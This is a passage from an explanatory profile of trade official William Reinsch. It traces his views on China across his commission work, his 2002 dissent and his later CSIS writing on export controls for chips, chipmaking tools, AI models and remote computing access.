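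Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, appointed Reinsch to the China commission on March 1, 2001, a month before he joined the NFTC. Harry Reid, Daschle's successor, repeatedly reappointed him to two-year terms. Two of his fellow commissioners had argued against his side before. Stephen Bryen, an original member, had debated Heinz in 1987. Fred Thompson, who had joined by 2005, had criticized the Clinton administration's China policy at the satellite hearings.

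Reinsch was elected chairman of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for 2011, and the chair alternates each year between Democratic and Republican appointees, according to the commission's *U.S.-China Economic Security Review Commission Announces 2011 Leadership* (2010). He was vice chairman in 2014 and chairman again in 2015.

### The 2002 dissent

The commission held nine hearings and heard 115 witnesses before it adopted its first report in July 2002. The vote was 11 to 1, with Reinsch dissenting. The majority believed that American money, technology and trade were helping China modernize its military. It wanted wider sanctions, stricter disclosure rules for Chinese companies that raised money in the United States, and a requirement that American companies report their investments in China and any jobs they moved there.

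Reinsch conceded that China was far from a democracy or a market economy and that it often failed to protect intellectual property or open its markets. But he said the majority ignored twenty years of progress and held China to a higher standard than other countries. In his view, the report "adds to the level of paranoia about China in this country" and might provoke the hostility it warned of. He thought the two countries would compete for influence in Asia whatever kind of government China had. He found it ironic that the majority criticized China for calling the United States a hegemon, or dominant power, while describing American interests in Asia in the same terms.

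On economics, he argued that China was following policies Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had used for years. He said China was different because of its size, and that the United States had done little to prepare for that. He wanted a long-term program to stay ahead in technology, which he called "running faster", and accused the majority of offering short-term protection. He also warned that the new disclosure rules would politicize capital markets and drive money out of the country.

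The report also challenged his own record at Commerce. The government had approved 23 licenses for controlled computers to China in 2000 but only two in 2001, and the commission inferred that most of the trade no longer needed a license. It cited a news report that China's nuclear weapons designers had illegally used American computers to simulate warhead explosions. Reinsch replied that this part of the report reflected "a Cold War mentality". He repeated his argument that computers had spread too widely to control and added that they gave Chinese people freer access to information. This was a fair point about ordinary computers, but it did not address the allegation about the weapons designers.

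The commissioners were closer on export controls than the vote suggests. Kenneth Lewis, a retired shipping executive who signed the report, wanted to deny China dual-use items with clear military uses that only American companies could make and that had no foreign equivalent. Reinsch had proposed something similar in 1997, when he urged the government to concentrate on "choke-point technologies". Larry Wortzel of the Heritage Foundation also signed but called the existing licensing process generally sound and some of the recommendations protectionist.

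Reinsch's two jobs drew at least one public criticism at the time. *In Search of an Enemy* (Rushford, 2002) describes a Washington Times column in which Frank Gaffney, who ran the Center for Security Policy, a hawkish think tank, praised the report and identified Reinsch only as a member of "the China lobby". Rushford, a trade journalist, sided with Reinsch and pointed out that the majority had connections of its own. Roger Robinson sat on the board of Gaffney's think tank, George Becker had led the steelworkers' union and Michael Wessel worked for a lobbying firm. The commission had also listed Reinsch's NFTC post in the report. None of this made him neutral, but Congress had filled the commission with people who already held strong views on trade with China.

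### How his view of China changed

The next report, in June 2004, passed 11 to 0. Reinsch said he signed it mostly because of what it left out, including several recommendations he disliked that the commission had dropped. He also considered the hearings balanced. He still objected to the report's tone, saying that "the indictments of China keep changing, but the verdict is always the same". He was also skeptical of the assumption that China would keep getting stronger while the United States got weaker, recalling that he and many others had wrongly said the same about Japan in the late 1980s. He thought the commission was paying too little attention to problems inside China, such as bad bank loans, that could slow its growth or threaten its government.

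The commission adopted its 2005 report by 11 to 1, though its letter to Congress doesn't name the dissenter. By 2011 Reinsch was chairman, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2011 Report to Congress* (2011) had unanimous support. In *Opening Remarks of Chairman William A. Reinsch on the 2011 Annual Report*, ten years after China joined the WTO, Reinsch (2011) credited it with lower tariffs but said it had "stepped backward" on fair treatment of foreign products. Since 2009 China had been shutting foreign goods out of government contracts, apparently to force companies to hand over technology. About eight in ten computers in China ran pirated operating systems. He also cited growing evidence that Beijing sponsored or tolerated computer break-ins, and he criticized China for harassing its neighbors' ships in the South China Sea.

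This sounds much like the catalog of complaints he had rejected in 2002, but he was speaking for the whole commission, and some of the complaints concerned later events. He also said he still supported bringing China into the international system. He added that it had been unrealistic to expect China to fit neatly into a Western order that had exploited and rejected it for 150 years.

In his own statement in the 2014 report, Reinsch wrote that he had "always been an optimist about the relationship" but that this view was "becoming increasingly untenable" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2014). He said China seemed to be pushing the United States to choose between a military confrontation and abandoning its friends in Asia, which he called "a dangerous path". He had hoped that China's new leaders would bring reform, but they were more aggressive toward their neighbors than their predecessors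 and quicker to silence critics at home. He still wanted to keep people who saw China as an existential threat out of power in Washington.

The newspaper asked him how this fit with the technology transfers of the Clinton years, some of which, it said, had improved China's missiles. Reinsch called the connection "a bit of a stretch". He said he was distinguishing the current Chinese government from earlier ones. Anyone could accuse him of changing his mind, he said, but "I would say it's because the Chinese changed theirs."

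That is a reasonable defense of his earlier judgment, but it weakens one of his arguments against sanctions. China had traded heavily with the United States for more than a decade after joining the WTO, and by his own account its government had become more repressive. His other argument, that foreign competitors will replace American sellers, does not depend on how China behaves.

In November 2015 he presented his last report as chairman, in a statement released by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2015). He said that President Xi Jinping had relied on subsidies and currency manipulation when the United States had expected reform. Among the commission's 37 recommendations, he highlighted one that Congress consider opening each sector of the American economy to Chinese investors only as far as China opened the same sector to Americans. Another was that Congress assess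 whether to allow companies to break into hackers' networks to recover or erase stolen data. In 2004 he had complained about his colleagues' "ham-handed" use of leverage. Reciprocal access is also a form of leverage, but it would directly burden Chinese investors, not the exporters he represented.

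## CSIS and the controls on AI chips and models

After leaving the National Foreign Trade Council, Reinsch advised the law firm Kelley Drye & Warren and became a distinguished fellow at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The Stimson Center's *Bill Reinsch cited in Politico on Trade21 initiative* lists export controls and sanctions among his subjects there, along with the digital economy and the future of the WTO. Around the start of 2018 he moved to CSIS, which announced that he was succeeding Scott Miller as Scholl Chair in International Business. CSIS's president, John Hamre, who had defended the 1999 computer limits as deputy defense secretary, welcomed him.

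Reinsch and Miller became the hosts of *The Trade Guys*, a weekly CSIS podcast. Reinsch also wrote a weekly column of about 900 words, mostly on parts of trade policy other than export controls. He compared export controls to quicksand, easy to get into and very hard to get out of, and said he returned to them only occasionally.

He seems to have given up the chair well before he retired in March 2026. He still signed a column as its holder in about October 2024, but a CSIS report that November called him a senior adviser. He kept his column and podcast when he retired.

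### The October 2022 chip rules

In October 2022, BIS, Reinsch's former bureau, began requiring licenses to sell China-bound high-end chips and chip design software that could improve Chinese AI systems and supercomputers. It also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. Officials would review some applications with a presumption of denial. BIS also changed its Entity List procedures, partly because a listed company could set up a shell company under a new name.

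*Export Control* (2022), Reinsch's CSIS column on the rules, began with the policy they replaced. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had said that for at least 25 years the United States had tried to keep its adversaries one or two generations behind in technology. Reinsch thought this had worked because American companies could sell China their older products and use the profits to develop the next generation, while China had less reason to develop its own technology when it could still buy much of America's.

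For more than a year, though, he had been suggesting that the policy "may have run out of gas". President Xi Jinping had chosen to develop Chinese technology independently, with the help of stolen American intellectual property. Worsening relations and wider U.S. sanctions had sped up that effort. Keeping China behind might no longer be enough. The Biden administration now wanted to degrade China's military capabilities, which in practice meant restoring controls on some items it had previously let companies export.

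Reinsch expected a second change, a return to the broad controls of the Cold War. Under China's doctrine of civil-military fusion, the government expects civilian companies to support the military when it calls on them. Reinsch concluded that China no longer had any reliable end users, so American officials could not keep separating civilian buyers from military ones, as his own computer rules had done in 1996. The administration had not gone that far and was adding companies to the Entity List one by one. His conclusion was a strong one to draw from a doctrine, because although any Chinese buyer might have to help the military, the actual risk depends on what the buyer has and whether the military wants it.

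Reinsch saw a benefit in denying China technology with military and human rights implications, but thought it would shrink if Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan did not cooperate. He was surprised that the administration had announced the rules before securing their agreement. He saw a risk of "over-control", his term for rules so strict that they damage American industry. Companies would lose revenue they needed for research, and China would have more reason to speed up its own technology development. He also expected China to retaliate.

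The last of these costs fits poorly with his account of why the old policy failed. If Xi had already decided on self-reliance, new controls could change the pace of the effort but not its direction. Reinsch made much the same point two years later in *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, a CSIS column from about October 2024, where he wrote that the controls had not changed China's policy but had "no doubt accelerated" it.

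Reinsch did not call for repealing the 2022 rules. He thought hawks had to acknowledge the economic damage of a near embargo and businesses had to accept that the old policy no longer worked. He wanted the government to avoid both over-control and "under-control", meaning rules so loose that they help adversaries, while trying to stay ahead by "running faster", the phrase from his 2002 dissent. His example of running faster was the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip production and research.

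### Replacing American suppliers

The 2024 column introduced a series of CSIS studies on how China was responding. Reinsch distinguished "designing out" American technology, which means finding another supplier for it, from "designing around" it, which means inventing something that makes it unnecessary.

The first study covered packaging, the stage at which manufacturers put finished chips into a protective case. Packaging used to be a cheap last step, but engineers can now stack or join several modest chips so that they perform like a more advanced one. A Chinese company can therefore get some of the benefit of an advanced chip without the machines needed to make it. Reinsch's examples included Huawei's work on stacked chips and a memory chip from YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory. Both dated from 2022, so the rules issued that October can hardly have prompted them, though earlier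 sanctions on Huawei may have.

The second study, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, 2024), came out that November and covered chipmaking equipment. A chip factory contains about 1,200 machines on average, many costing millions of dollars. American companies are among the leaders in machines that deposit thin films on a silicon wafer, machines that etch patterns into those films, inspection equipment and testing equipment. Manufacturers in Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Israel and South Korea compete with the American companies in parts of the market, and Chinese manufacturers are catching up.

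Reinsch and colleagues reported that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chipmaking equipment rose from 21 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2023. In the first eight months of 2023, they won 47 percent of equipment tenders from Chinese chip foundries. Sales at Naura, one of the two main Chinese toolmakers, grew by about half in 2023. An investor in YMTC told the Financial Times that the company preferred Chinese equipment if it was usable, then equipment from any country except the United States, and failing that, a new machine developed with a supplier.

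The American rules gave foreign competitors an opportunity. Japan and the Netherlands adopted looser controls in 2023 that still let their companies keep technicians in Chinese factories, where customers depend on them for servicing. The United States also claims authority over some foreign-made machines, if a machine contains enough controlled American parts, typically 10 or 25 percent of its value, or was made directly with certain American technology. According to people in the industry, foreign toolmakers were responding by removing American parts. One Japanese company was reportedly advertising that its machines fell outside the American rules.

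Some of the best evidence came from economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who found that American suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent after the U.S. government announced controls on Chinese companies. Non-American suppliers to the same kind of customers saw revenue and profits rise. This supports Reinsch's old argument about foreign availability.

The evidence that American companies were losing business more widely was less complete. In early 2024 China accounted for 45 percent of revenue at the major Western toolmakers, nearly double its share a year before, and some American companies' sales there were growing. Chinese factories were expanding rapidly and stockpiling machines in case of further controls. The American companies told CSIS that they would have sold even more if customers had not been avoiding them, but little public data was available to check this. The companies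 also had an interest in the study's findings, and two American equipment makers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for it.

Reinsch and his co-authors called extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines a prime example of the power of export controls. These machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. Huawei and a partner had patented a way to get similar results from older machines by repeating the patterning steps, but analysts doubted that it would work for the most advanced chips. Reinsch and his co-authors thought unilateral controls on tools that several countries could supply mainly moved sales to suppliers in other countries. The United States also lost information, because American companies that sell to Chinese factories learn what those factories can do.

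They proposed that the Commerce Department first survey toolmakers to measure the losses. Washington could then offer allies intelligence or economic benefits if they tightened their own controls, and drop some disputed restrictions, such as those on equipment for older chips and some memory. They admitted that loosening the American rules would not, by itself, win back Chinese customers who had stopped trusting American suppliers.

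Reinsch had suspected that the remaining studies would reach conclusions similar to those of the first, but the one on chip design only partly did. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, which he wrote with Junusova and published in October 2025, covered the software that engineers use to lay out a chip and check that a factory can make it. Reinsch and Junusova saw a slow decline in the American share of this market and warned that companies could lose important revenue from China. But they ranked the shortage of skilled workers and poor enforcement of export controls as bigger threats to American economic security than Chinese substitution. Applied Materials and Onto paid for this study too, along with an industry group for design software companies.

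Anue (鉅亨網), a Taiwanese financial news service, reported some of the study's figures. The three leading American suppliers still had about 80 percent of the Chinese market in 2023, down from 90 percent six years earlier. Chinese software covered about 70 percent of design tool categories. Chip designers also need programs that work together from start to finish, which makes it harder to replace American products one at a time. The American suppliers' share began falling well before the 2022 rules, so the rules cannot explain all of the decline.

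### Huawei's output

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations reached a different conclusion about chips themselves in December 2025. The Trump administration had just announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to China, partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire compared the two companies' published plans and found that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's next chip, due in 2026, would be less powerful than its best existing one.

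McGuire then multiplied each chip's computing power by the number each company might make. One set of assumptions used the high end of public estimates for Huawei, and a second doubled those figures.

| Year | Huawei chips, main estimate | Huawei chips, doubled estimate | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, doubled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | About 5% |
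| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | About 2% |

Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's newest chips even lower, at less than 1 percent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. McGuire attributed the gap largely to equipment controls. Without EUV machines, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, had not moved beyond 7-nanometer production, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Some of Huawei's supply came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had illicitly made nearly three million of the silicon pieces that go into Huawei's AI chips.

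These figures are consistent with Reinsch's claim that controls speed up Chinese substitution. He was mostly measuring who sells machines to Chinese factories, while McGuire was measuring the computing power of the chips those factories make. A factory can replace its American etching machines with Chinese ones and still be unable to make a chip that competes with Nvidia's. Huawei could also progress rapidly and still fall further behind, because on McGuire's assumptions it would make five times as many AI chips in 2027 as in 2025, but Nvidia would be making more and much better ones.

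McGuire's figures for 2026 and 2027 were forecasts, and neither he nor Reinsch could observe what China would have done without the controls. China had wanted to replace American chip technology for decades, and American sanctions on the telecommunications company ZTE in 2018 had already made the goal more urgent. The jump in Chinese equipment purchases after 2022 is good evidence that the controls accelerated the effort, but it does not show by how much. McGuire's evidence is stronger on the immediate question, and it shows that China had no substitute for advanced American AI chips.

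Reinsch accepted in 2024 that the controls had held China back in the short term, but thought the harm to American companies might outweigh the benefit within a few years. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working toward 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Even if they reach that goal, the remaining 30 percent could include the machines that matter most for AI.

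McGuire expected Huawei to have nothing more powerful than the H200 until the end of 2027. He calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. China could not easily buy an equivalent elsewhere, so the H200 was a reasonable product to control under the foreign availability test that Reinsch had long used, although his concern about lost revenue still applied.

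### Export controls on Anthropic's models

In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company. Reinsch wrote about the decision in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a CSIS column published between the end of March, when he retired, and late July. He left the details to other writers and used the decision to explain why officials find it so hard to avoid both controlling too little and controlling too much.

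Here he worried most that strict controls would send foreign customers to other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own. The alternatives might be worse than the American product, but customers would prefer them to nothing. He said the same thing had happened with night vision equipment, satellites, high-performance computers, encryption and chips. The risk may be greater with AI models, since a customer can often switch to another model without building a factory or replacing any machines. The size of the risk depends on how well the other model does the job.

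Reinsch thought both sides of the debate were wrong. The hawks wanted to keep the best technology at home, assuming that American products would always be better. He thought this underestimated the damage to American companies, and to national security if a foreign competitor eventually produced something superior. The doves wanted to "flood the zone" by exporting American technology so widely that the whole world came to depend on it, which in his view ignored the likelihood that some of it would reach China and Russia through careless checks on customers or smuggling. Such leakage had mattered less when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind it, but he wrote that it could matter a lot with China so close in AI.

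He also thought AI models posed an unprecedented problem. Whether or not AI threatened human survival, it seemed clear to him that "uncontrolled, unregulated access to the technology is dangerous". He expected Anthropic to settle the matter by adding cyber defenses and testing until the government was satisfied. He doubted this solution would last, because in his experience no technical fix was permanent or foolproof.

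That left Reinsch without a policy he liked. He compared U.S. competition with China to a marathon, which a runner can win only by running faster or tripping the other runner. Export controls were a way of tripping China, but their limits were so serious that he again preferred that the United States run faster.

This is sensible advice for a government deciding how much to spend on research, but it gives little help to an official deciding whether a foreign company may use a particular model. Running faster takes money, and Reinsch had argued for years that much of it came from foreign sales, so the official must still weigh revenue against the risk of misuse. A faster American industry would also not stop a criminal from misusing a model it had already released.

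### Remote access to chips

In 2022 Reinsch called export controls "an eternal cat and mouse game" in which each side always has another move. Chinese companies, for example, could rent American chips without importing them. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips could legally train an AI model on them in a Malaysian data center.

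BIS narrowed that opening on November 16, 2026. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that will provide large amounts of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for licenses, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

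Reinsch and Miller discussed remote access on their podcast on November 23. The next day, according to his CSIS profile, Reinsch published the column "Loopholes Are for Exporters, Not Just Taxpayers." His earlier arguments suggest two ways to judge the new rule. Closing the rental route addresses under-control by making the existing chip controls harder to avoid. But the licensing burden falls on data centers in countries that Washington wants as customers, and over-control becomes a greater danger if those data centers can find another supplier. McGuire's figures suggest that few of them could replace Nvidia with Huawei soon, because Huawei was not expected to make enough chips even for China.
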